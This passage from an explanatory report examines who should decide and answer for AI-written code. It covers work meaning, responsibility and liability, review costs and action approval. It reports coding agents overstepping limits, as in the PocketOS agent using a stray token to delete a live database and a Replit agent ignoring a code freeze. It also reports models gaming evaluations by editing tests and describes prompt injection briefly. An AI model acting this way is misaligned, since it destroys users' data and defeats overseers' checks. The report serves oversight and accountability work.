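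None of these benchmarks tests software design directly, but they suggest where the competence argument still applies. Finding out why the March average is −42 resembles a TasteVal problem because each guess is quick to check, and an agent may already choose its next check better than many developers would. Whether to keep the water levels depends on what the data are for, which can't be settled by a test score. Even there, the hydrologist's advantage may come more from knowing what her group plans to study than from better judgment, and the agent could use that knowledge if she wrote it down. The competence argument is therefore a stronger reason to ask her what the data are for than to have her approve every change.

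### Answering for the result

One Microsoft developer said that approving code "puts my name on it". Similarly, if the river group publishes a false trend, its members will have to explain it, however good the agent's reasoning was, and they can hardly do so if they had no real say in the decision. This accountability is a reason to give whoever signs off the time and information to refuse, even if AI judgment became better than human judgment in every respect.

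### Whether deciding makes work meaningful

Choudhuri and colleagues put most weight on a third argument, drawing on research into motivation and job design, that people find work meaningful when they create something themselves and control the decisions that shape it. One developer wanted to keep writing code instead of passing a finished design to AI, because they enjoyed solving the problems that came up. Choudhuri and colleagues warn against building a professional identity on what AI cannot yet do, because that shrinks with each new model. They recommend building it on good judgment, and including good judgment in job descriptions and promotion criteria.

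For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it introduced AI tools. Some described losing satisfaction in their work and their sense of themselves as skilled makers, though few objected to AI itself. The company had pushed adoption hard, with "AI ambassadors" and a scale on which staff rated their own use, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from AI and how much from the pressure to use it.

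In Wu and colleagues' survey, 72% of developers said agents made coding more enjoyable. About a quarter said this but also agreed that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Both can be true, because a day with fewer tedious tasks can be more pleasant and still leave someone with less to be proud of.

It is unclear whether developers still find the work meaningful if they keep only the decisions. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose AI agents had written both the specification and the code for a project. About half (52%) said they had made the main decisions in the code, but only 27% felt that the code was truly theirs. One student compared their own role to an engineer's and the AI's to a bricklayer's. The difference between the two figures suggests that people can own the ideas in software without feeling that they made it, though a small group of students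 doing coursework can't settle the question for professionals.

If so, developers who love writing code may find judgment a poor substitute for it. A compulsory sign-off would leave them in charge of the result but wouldn't restore the part they enjoy, which they lose at the action boundary. But one developer who loved coding was willing to hand it over completely because there was too much to do.

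Meaning also differs from competence and accountability because it mainly concerns the person doing the work. If a developer enjoys writing the import script by hand and the delay does little harm, that is a good reason to let them. But whether the hydrologist would find it satisfying to decide how to treat missing readings is a poor basis for choosing who decides, because everyone who later uses the river data has a stake in that choice.

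## Responsibility, accountability and liability for AI-written code

If the river group publishes a false trend because an import script deleted valid water-level readings, people will ask who was responsible. They could mean who caused the mistake, who should have prevented it, who has to answer for it, or who is legally liable. These questions often have different answers, as they did in an accident at a small software company in April 2026.

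### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts what happened next, largely from posts by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential, then found an API token (a digital key that lets one program give instructions to another) in an unrelated file. It used the token to make Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy the backups too.

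Several earlier choices had made this possible. PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. The token on the developer's machine gave access to the company's entire Railway account. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which level of access to choose. Railway's website held every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could undo it, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume at once.

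The outage lasted more than 30 hours. Some rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect their cars, and PocketOS began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then contacted Crane, and his team restored the data within about 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used.

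Crane blamed "systemic failures" in how the industry connects agents to live systems, as Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions, though he acknowledged that the older route lacked the delay. Many people online blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane and Railway both had a stake in who was blamed, but they agree that the agent sent the command, the token permitted it, and Railway's system carried it out immediately.

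### Four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and four senses much like his are useful for software.

| Sense | What it asks | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose action or omission contributed to it? | The agent's command, PocketOS's handling of the token, Railway's immediate deletion |
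| Duty to prevent it | Whose job was it to guard against this? | PocketOS for its keys and the agent's access, Railway for safe deletion, arguably Cursor for stopping risky commands |
| Accountability | Who has to explain it and bear the consequences? | Crane to his customers, Railway to Crane |
| Legal liability | Whom can the law compel to pay? | Unsettled that week, when Crane said he had contacted lawyers |

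One party can be responsible in some of these senses and not others. Railway repaired the damage and explained itself publicly, while maintaining that a customer's agent had started the incident. Crane didn't send the command, but he had to answer to the rental companies because they were his customers. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, lists him as a deployer. This label records his role in putting the agent to use, not how much blame he deserves.

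The agent appears only in the first row. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it gave one, with an apology and a list of the rules it had broken. But a language model composes such an account afterward from the conversation, so the account is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Accountability involves both explaining an outcome and bearing its consequences, and the agent could at best do the first because it had nothing to lose.

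### Does accountability require a person to decide?

Many developers keep a decision for themselves because they will have to answer for it. As a general argument for human decision authority, this has four premises:

1. Someone has to be accountable for what the software does.
2. Only people can be accountable.
3. It is fair to hold people accountable for an outcome only if they could control it.
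4. Controlling an outcome requires decision authority over the work that produces it.

Therefore, a person must hold decision authority over AI-written code.

It is hard to dispute that someone has to be accountable, at least for software that can hurt people or corrupt findings. For now, only people can be accountable, provided that "people" includes organizations, which can pay compensation and change how they work. Retraining an AI agent or switching it off may prevent another accident, but it doesn't help anyone already harmed. Developers mostly agree that accountability stays with people. The professionals whom Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed described AI as an assistant, an intern or a partner, and one estimated that it did 70% of the coding, but they kept responsibility for final decisions themselves.

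The dispute is mainly about control. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that nobody has enough of it over a machine that learns, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Neither of them can fairly be blamed for its actions, and nor can the machine. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they cause. He had in mind machines that keep learning while in use. A coding agent's model usually stays fixed as it works, but its users can't reliably predict its actions either, so his argument applies to it too.

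But PocketOS could have prevented the deletion without predicting it. Nine months earlier, an agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. By April 2026, anyone connecting an agent to live data could have known that such accidents happen. A token limited to the staging environment would have blocked the command, whatever led the agent to try it. People can restrict what an agent can do without knowing what it will attempt, and this closes much of Matthias's gap.

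His argument is stronger for subtle faults. Suppose the agent that fixed the river group's import script picked a library that misreads dates from one older sensor. The library's authors, the company that trained the model, the developer and the reviewer might all have worked with reasonable care, and none of them could easily have caught the fault. Perhaps nobody deserves much blame. Somebody still has to tell the readers of the group's paper what went wrong and correct the record, and the group can accept that duty without being at fault.

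In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human, who had little control over it. She names this person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. The operators thought it was closed because of a control room light that indicated only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

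A reviewer may approve a pull request because the tests passed, even though the tests never covered the fault. A developer may have only a few minutes to approve 4,000 changed lines. Both are easy to blame because they have formal authority to refuse the change, but they have little effective authority to do so.

Crane is a less clear case. His company chose to run the agent where it could find a powerful key, and could have kept the two apart. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News, and Railway's confusing tokens and missing delay help explain why. Some readers called the accident entirely his fault, but that ignores the changes Railway has since made. An employee who had merely started the agent that morning with keys the company provided would have been a true moral crumple zone, but Crane had far more control than that.

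The weakest premise is the last one, that controlling an outcome requires decision authority over the work. In many legal systems, an employer is already liable for harm its staff cause in the course of their work, even if no manager knew about the act. The usual justification is that the employer picks the staff, sets working conditions, profits from the work and can insure against mistakes. All of this is also true of a company that runs coding agents. PocketOS could have controlled the outcome by limiting the token, without anyone having to approve or reject the deletion.

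The comparison with employees has limits because employees partly control themselves. They can question an odd instruction or point out that a job belongs to someone else, and they have a reputation to protect. The practitioners whom Murali Rani and colleagues interviewed saw AI's inability to negotiate responsibilities as a gap in working with it. Making the organization liable also doesn't settle who gets blamed inside it. A company could compensate its customers and then dismiss the developer who clicked "approve", which would still leave that developer in the crumple zone.

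The argument supports the narrower conclusion that people must control what an agent can reach, which of its actions take effect without approval, and how to undo them. They don't have to approve every change, but they do need to decide specific questions, such as whether to delete a row or blank a cell, when neither limits nor tests would reveal a wrong answer.

### What open-source projects require

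Anyone can propose changes to open-source software, and the maintainers who accept them have often never met the contributors, so projects have had to write down who is accountable for AI-written code. A rule that names an accountable person is fair only if that person has the means to recognize a bad change and the power to stop it.

Contributors to the Linux kernel sign off on each patch (a proposed change) with a line that gives their name and certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the license, sign off and take "full responsibility for the contribution".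 This last duty makes contributors answerable for faults in the code, whereas the certificate covers only their right to submit it.

The kernel's rules also give contributors some control. An AI assistant "must never send anything itself", so a person has to submit every patch. This is L3 on the five-level scale. When an assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a program that triggers the bug, and then check that its fix works. It must also report anything it could not build or test. This gives the contributor evidence to examine as well as code. But the rules don't limit how much AI-written code someone may submit, so a contributor can still sign for more code than they understand.

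Maintainers still have to check AI-written code, even though the contributor is fully responsible for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the Linux kernel, submitted fixes for problems found by AI-assisted testing and told reviewers to verify everything independently. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who leads the project, opposes a ban on AI tools.

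The Linux kernel project has kept its rule on responsibility but dropped a rule on disclosure. Its documentation previously asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" in the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, reasoning that product names gave companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. That October, Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the project had since decided to drop the line altogether. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the suggestion was to explain this in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, rather than in the changelog, which stays with the code.

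This doesn't change who is accountable, since the same person signs off either way, but it does make the causes of defects harder to trace. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI introduced them. The objection is fair, because a project can't learn from its mistakes by comparing the fault rates of AI-written and human-written patches if it doesn't know which are which. The post goes too far in predicting that the kernel's license will become unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated material has no copyright protection and applicants for registration must identify the AI-generated parts. People wrote millions of lines of the kernel before these tools existed, and the post concedes that the law is unsettled.

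LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a more demanding policy in early 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor always counts as the author, is fully accountable, and should be able to answer reviewers' questions about the work. The policy also bars agents from acting in the project's online spaces without a person's approval. Being able to answer questions is a better test of accountability than a signature, because a reviewer can check it. If the river group's developer couldn't explain why the new script deletes rows, a colleague would find out by asking.

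QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, uses the same certificate as the kernel but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In June 2025, the project adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated content. It reasoned that contributors must know the copyright and license status of what they submit, and that nobody can be sure of this for the output of a model trained on other people's code. Contributors could still use AI to research a technique or look for bugs, as long as none of its output went into the contribution, so the policy amounts to a limit of L2.

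The two projects disagree about whether a person can honestly certify code that a model wrote. The kernel project lets each contributor decide and take the risk, whereas QEMU refused such code, so its contributors did not have to decide. A ban gives the accountable person more control, since people write everything they sign for. But it relies on contributors' honesty, because reviewers can't reliably recognize AI-written code, and it gives up any benefit the tools could have provided.

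### What scholarly publishers require

If the river group publishes its trend, the scientists also come under the rules of academic journals, which explicitly hold only people accountable. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in many fields, has held since 2023 that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. They also can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, because they aren't legal entities. Human authors are fully responsible for a manuscript, including any parts that an AI tool produced.

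The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ties this responsibility more closely to control. Under its recommendations, an author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the article, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Accountability means ensuring that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. Requiring final approval gives every author a veto over publication.

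This veto covers the article, but the river group's error is in a script that most of the authors may never open. An author can approve every sentence in the paper without learning that the script deleted a tenth of the water levels. Where a journal requires authors to disclose their use of AI, readers may learn that an agent wrote the script, but disclosure alone wouldn't reveal the missing rows. The publishing rules hold authors responsible for the analysis but leave them to work out how to check it.

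### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these rules in requiring organizations to equip the person in charge. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is close to what Elish's operators lacked. An overseer with no time to review the output or no power to reject it would fall short of that standard.

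Article 14 also names *automation bias*, which it describes as the possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on an AI system's output. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A warning in the manual might satisfy this modest requirement, but people can know about a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the duty falls mainly on providers, although automation bias also depends on where and how people use the system. A tool's maker can't stop an employer from giving one person two hundred approvals a day. Article 26's requirement for support could cover that case, but the article doesn't mention automation bias.

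The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Even then, the rules will rarely cover a coding agent, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use. For example, if a developer uses an agent to build a hiring system, Article 14 requires human oversight of the hiring system but not of the agent.

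The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. National laws that implement the directive must apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective product injures someone, its manufacturer is liable for compensation even if it was not careless. This basic rule applies whether a person or an AI agent wrote the faulty code. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

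This is a legal answer to much of Matthias's problem, because a manufacturer can be liable for a fault it neither foresaw nor approved. It can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though countries may restrict this defense. Control still matters for defects that arise after the sale, because the manufacturer remains liable for them if they come from something within its control, such as a software update or the lack of a needed security update. The directive doesn't give the employee who reviews the code any more time or authority, although it may give the company a financial reason to provide them.

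The directive also leaves out much of the harm that faulty code causes. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes. It therefore wouldn't have covered PocketOS's lost bookings even if the accident had happened in Europe a year later, and it wouldn't cover the river group's missing water levels. Compensation for losses like these depends on contracts and ordinary national law, and many software contracts limit what the supplier has to pay.

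The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. If the river scientists simply publish their import script for others to use, the directive doesn't make them liable for it. But if a company builds the script into a flood alarm that it sells to households, and the alarm fails because of the deleted rows, the company is liable for the resulting harm, even though it didn't write the script.

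## Over-reliance, and when checking is worth its cost

Whoever is held responsible for the deleted rows, somebody in the river group could have caught the deletion earlier by checking the agent's work. But no group has time to check everything an agent produces. The fault in the script doesn't by itself prove that the developer relied on the agent too much, because that also depends on how long a check would have taken and how likely it was to find the fault.

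### Trust, reliance and attention

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. *Reliance*, by contrast, is something people do. A developer who expects a coding agent to read the dates in the sensor files correctly trusts it. If the developer then merges the import fix without opening any of the files, they are relying on it.

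Trust makes reliance more likely, but people can have one without the other. A developer who doubts the agent may still merge its fix because the hydrologist needs the averages for a talk, while another who trusts it completely may read every line because the group's rules require it. Developers' self-reported trust in AI, as in Stack Overflow's surveys, is therefore weak evidence of how much they check.

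*Over-reliance* means using AI output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes justify, such as merging a change to how the script treats missing readings after reading only its title. *Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake. For example, a developer might have an agent correct the spelling in code comments and then look up every corrected word in a dictionary, which takes more effort than catching the mistakes is worth.

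Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call how closely trust follows differences in ability its resolution. A developer who trusts an agent equally to rename a variable and to convert time zones has poor resolution, and will probably check the renaming too much or the conversion too little.

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Suppose an agent merges small fixes by itself and logs each one. The developer reads the log daily in March, weekly in April and not at all by June, and so misses an entry about deleted rows.

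*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, which researchers call an omission error. For example, an AI reviewer finds nothing wrong with the import fix, so the developer doesn't look for missing rows. People can also follow the system's bad advice, which is a commission error. The agent might attribute the gaps in the water levels to a dead battery, and the developer might repeat this in the group's paper even though the raw file, open in another window, contains the readings.

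Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. They also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which is a reason to doubt that the AI Act's requirement to keep overseers "aware" of it will achieve much.

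Missing a fault doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that even a person who monitors a system as often as they should will miss some failures. To call someone complacent, we need to know how much they should have checked.

### A rule for when to check

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the change has a fault
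- *d*, the chance that the check finds the fault if there is one
- *L*, the loss if the fault gets through
- *c*, the cost of the check

If nobody checks, the average loss per change is p × L. If somebody does, they pay c every time and still suffer the faults that the check misses, for an average of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of an agent's changes have a fault, a careful reading finds 70% of faults, each fault costs the group $2,000 in repeated analysis, and reading a change takes $40 of the developer's time. Reading a change then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $70, which is more than $40, so the developer should check. If only 1% of changes have a fault, reading saves an average of $14, so the developer should skip it. Checking breaks even when one change in 35 has a fault.

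| Change | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change | 0.05 | 0.7 | $2,000 | $40 | $70 | Yes |
| Simple change | 0.01 | 0.7 | $2,000 | $40 | $14 | No |
| Simple change that affects published data | 0.01 | 0.7 | $20,000 | $40 | $140 | Yes |
| Typical change, reader unfamiliar with the sensors | 0.05 | 0.3 | $2,000 | $40 | $30 | No |

Accepting code unread can therefore be reasonable, even though it will occasionally let a fault through. Reading a hundred of the simple changes would cost $4,000 and prevent an average of $1,400 in losses.

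A decision can also be wrong even when it turns out well. If the developer merges a hundred typical changes unread, this saves $4,000 of reading but lets through an average of $7,000 in faults that reading would have caught. About 95 of the changes will be fine, so skipping the check will look like good judgment on most days, but it is over-reliance even in those 95 cases.

For people who don't understand the code, as in the last row of the table, reading a change is a poor use of time, but that is no reason to merge it. The rule only compares checking a change with accepting it unchecked, and the group can also reject it. An unread change with a 5% chance of a $2,000 fault costs $100 on average, so the group is better off rejecting it if it saves them less than that.

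A different check is often the best option. The developer could run the old and new scripts on last year's files and compare the tables. If this costs $5 and finds 60% of faults, it saves $60 on average. When the tables match, the chance of a remaining fault falls from 5% to about 2.1% (0.05 × 0.4 ÷ 0.97). If reading the code as well would find 70% of the faults that the comparison missed, it would now save about $29 on average, less than its $40 cost. Reading might find fewer if those faults are subtle, or more if no table would reveal them, such as a password left in the code.

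The rule is based on averages, so it suits a group that makes many small changes and can absorb an occasional loss, but not one where a single fault could end the project, for example by deleting the only copy of the data. People also tend to set L too low if they count only their own losses. If the river group publishes a false trend, much of the harm falls on people who use the paper. The formula also omits two benefits of reading code, which helps developers understand their software and keep their skills.

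### How often agents' changes are faulty

There is no single figure for p, because it depends on the agent, the task and what counts as a fault. For demanding work, the closest thing to a measurement is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It tests whether an AI-written change is good enough for a project's maintainers to merge. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The prompts leave some requirements unstated, and the grading covers what a thorough developer would infer, such as the need to fix the same bug in a related part of the code. Similarly, an agent making the import fix may handle −999 but overlook the −99 from the older sensors.

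In Cognition's October results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Each solution earns a weighted total for the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails a "blocking" criterion, so these scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which launched the benchmark's first version, distinguishes this score from the pass rate. Because no solution can score above 100%, Opus 5.5's average of 45.5% does mean that it failed a blocking criterion in at most 54.5% of its attempts.

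Even so, a value near 0.5 is too high to use in the rule for an ordinary fix, because p is probably far lower for a small, clearly described change. Cognition chose large, difficult tasks with incomplete instructions, and a solution can fail for poor design that would never cost the river group $2,000. The benchmark also measures how well the agent works independently, while a developer can answer its questions and correct its course.

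The gaps between models are more useful for everyday work. Grok 4.7 was 7 percentage points behind Opus 5.5 on the previous version of the benchmark and 17 points behind on version 2.0, where the standard solutions change 89% more lines of code. A developer who had learned how far to trust Grok 4.7 on smaller jobs would expect too much of it on larger ones.

Passing tests lowers p, but perhaps by less than developers expect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. Agents have improved since then, and maintainers reject changes for many reasons besides faults. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on real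 tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. That standard is also demanding, but the result is a reason not to assume that the top model on a benchmark will do a whole job well.

### When agents cheat

Some faults come from agents that cheat by exploiting the task to get a passing result instead of doing it. For example, an agent could make a failing test pass by editing the test.

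The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for this behavior in its tests of advanced models, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. A developer can't use that rate as p, because it leaves out honest mistakes and comes from an unusual kind of work. The tests involve breaking into simulated systems, where looking for a way around an obstacle is close to the task itself. An agent fixing an import script has less reason to look for workarounds.

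Cheating also reduces d. If an agent has changed a test so that it passes, rerunning the test won't reveal the fault. A comparison with last year's table still works, as long as the agent can't edit the table.

### Estimating the numbers from experience

Developers could estimate p for their own work by counting the faults they find, but this takes many checks. In the worked example, reading is worthwhile if more than one change in 35 has a fault. At exactly that rate, a reader who catches 70% of faults would find one in about 2% of changes. The reader would have to check about 150 changes without finding a fault to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is lower than one in 35. At $40 per change, that costs $6,000, and a new model or a new kind of task would make the estimate out of date.

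It is even harder to know d, because people don't notice the faults they miss. They may misjudge it most in fields next to their own. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) describe professionals who use AI to work in neighboring fields, where the work feels familiar but they can't reliably judge the AI's reasoning. A software developer may read the import script easily without knowing that deleting a tenth of the water levels matters to a hydrologist. The hydrologist would know that at once, but might not see from the code that it deletes them. Yang and Ma propose that a chatbot should give stronger warnings in fields where its user has declared little expertise. In their pilot, four language models adjusted their warnings to the user's profile, but the pilot didn't test whether the warnings helped anyone judge an answer better.

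The cost of a check is easier to observe, but it changes as agents produce more code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Coding agents made developers more productive at coding, but code reviews took longer, included more comments and led to revisions more often. The extra revisions could mean that agents' changes had more faults or that reviewers had become stricter. Either way, a team that estimates c from last year's reviews will probably set it too low.

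People can misjudge L just as badly. The developer who gave PocketOS's agent a routine task in a test environment had little reason to expect it to delete live data, because the token that allowed the deletion was in an unrelated file.

### How well developers judge AI's effect on their work

The best-known evidence on how well developers judge the time AI saves them comes from a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

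The slowdown finding is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

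METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment left out many of the tasks where AI helps most. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

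Developers' forecasts in the second experiment may have been somewhat informative. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. With data this noisy, the difference could be chance. If it is real, developers have some sense of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would have some resolution but poor calibration.

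More recent self-reports are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. This may be partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an attractive dashboard when a plain table would do.

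The survey can't establish whether these estimates are right, but some appear inflated. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

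Developers' impressions of a tool can also become outdated within months. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training language models run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show the total benefit of AI, but it shows how quickly that benefit can grow. A developer who formed their opinion of agents on Opus 4.6 in the spring might now rely on them too little.

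All these studies are about speed or value, and none asked developers to estimate how often AI's code was wrong. There is reason to doubt that they would estimate this any better. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how long their work took even though they could time it, and they have even less evidence about faults that nobody notices.

### Control as a sign of appropriate reliance

People struggle to estimate these quantities, so a sign of over-reliance that is easier to see would help. For *Towards an Appropriate Level of Reliance on AI*, Ferino, Hoda and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 software developers about working with language models. They developed a preliminary framework that uses the developer's level of control to help identify both over-reliance and under-reliance.

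Control has the advantage that a team can observe it without knowing p. A colleague can see whether a developer specifies how to treat missing readings, reads the finished change, or lets the agent merge it.

But how much control is appropriate still depends on the quantities in the rule. A developer who lets an agent correct and merge the spelling in code comments gives up nearly all control, and is right to. A developer who approves each of the agent's commands and reads every line of the import fix keeps a lot of control, but may still rely on the agent too much if they have never heard of the −99 readings. Their check has a low d, which is easy to overlook because they put so much effort into it. The interviews can show how developers understand control, but not how many faults get through at each level. To measure that, researchers would have to record how much control developers kept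 and count the faults they caught and missed.

Control is more informative when a developer compares their own habits over time or between tasks. Suppose they read every change to the import scripts in March but only one in ten by June, with the same agent and the same kind of work. They are probably becoming complacent, unless they have new evidence that faults are rarer or matter less, or they were reading too much in March. If they spend two minutes checking a spelling correction and the same time checking a new treatment of missing readings, they are almost certainly wasting time on the first or taking too great a risk with the second.

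## How developers review code and approve agents' actions

A developer using a coding agent reviews the code it changes. While the agent works, the developer also decides whether it may run a command, open a file or connect to a server. This second check, called action approval, matters even when the finished code has no faults.

### Why clean code is not enough

Suppose the agent tests its import fix on real data. It finds the server password in a settings file, logs in and runs the new script on the group's live database, overwriting last night's records. It then opens a pull request with three changed lines, all correct. A careful reviewer would find nothing wrong, because the pull request shows neither the password that the agent read nor the records it overwrote. Code review could not have caught the deletion of PocketOS's database either, because the command was never part of a code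 change. Outsiders can exploit the same gap by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, an attack called *prompt injection*. The agent may then send the group's unpublished data to a stranger and still write a correct fix.

Approving an action is also harder than reviewing code. As Wu and colleagues point out, a code reviewer examines finished work and can return to it later, while someone approving an action has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of a task. The request may include little information to help them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files and links 105 of them to how users approved actions. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the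 request showed a command but not its effect on files (a few reports involved both). Because every report describes harm, the collection can't show how often approval requests prevent it.

Products differ in how much information their approval requests show the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most informative requests show a plan or a preview of the edited lines, but most requests in practice show only a raw command on a single line.

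### What developers say they approve

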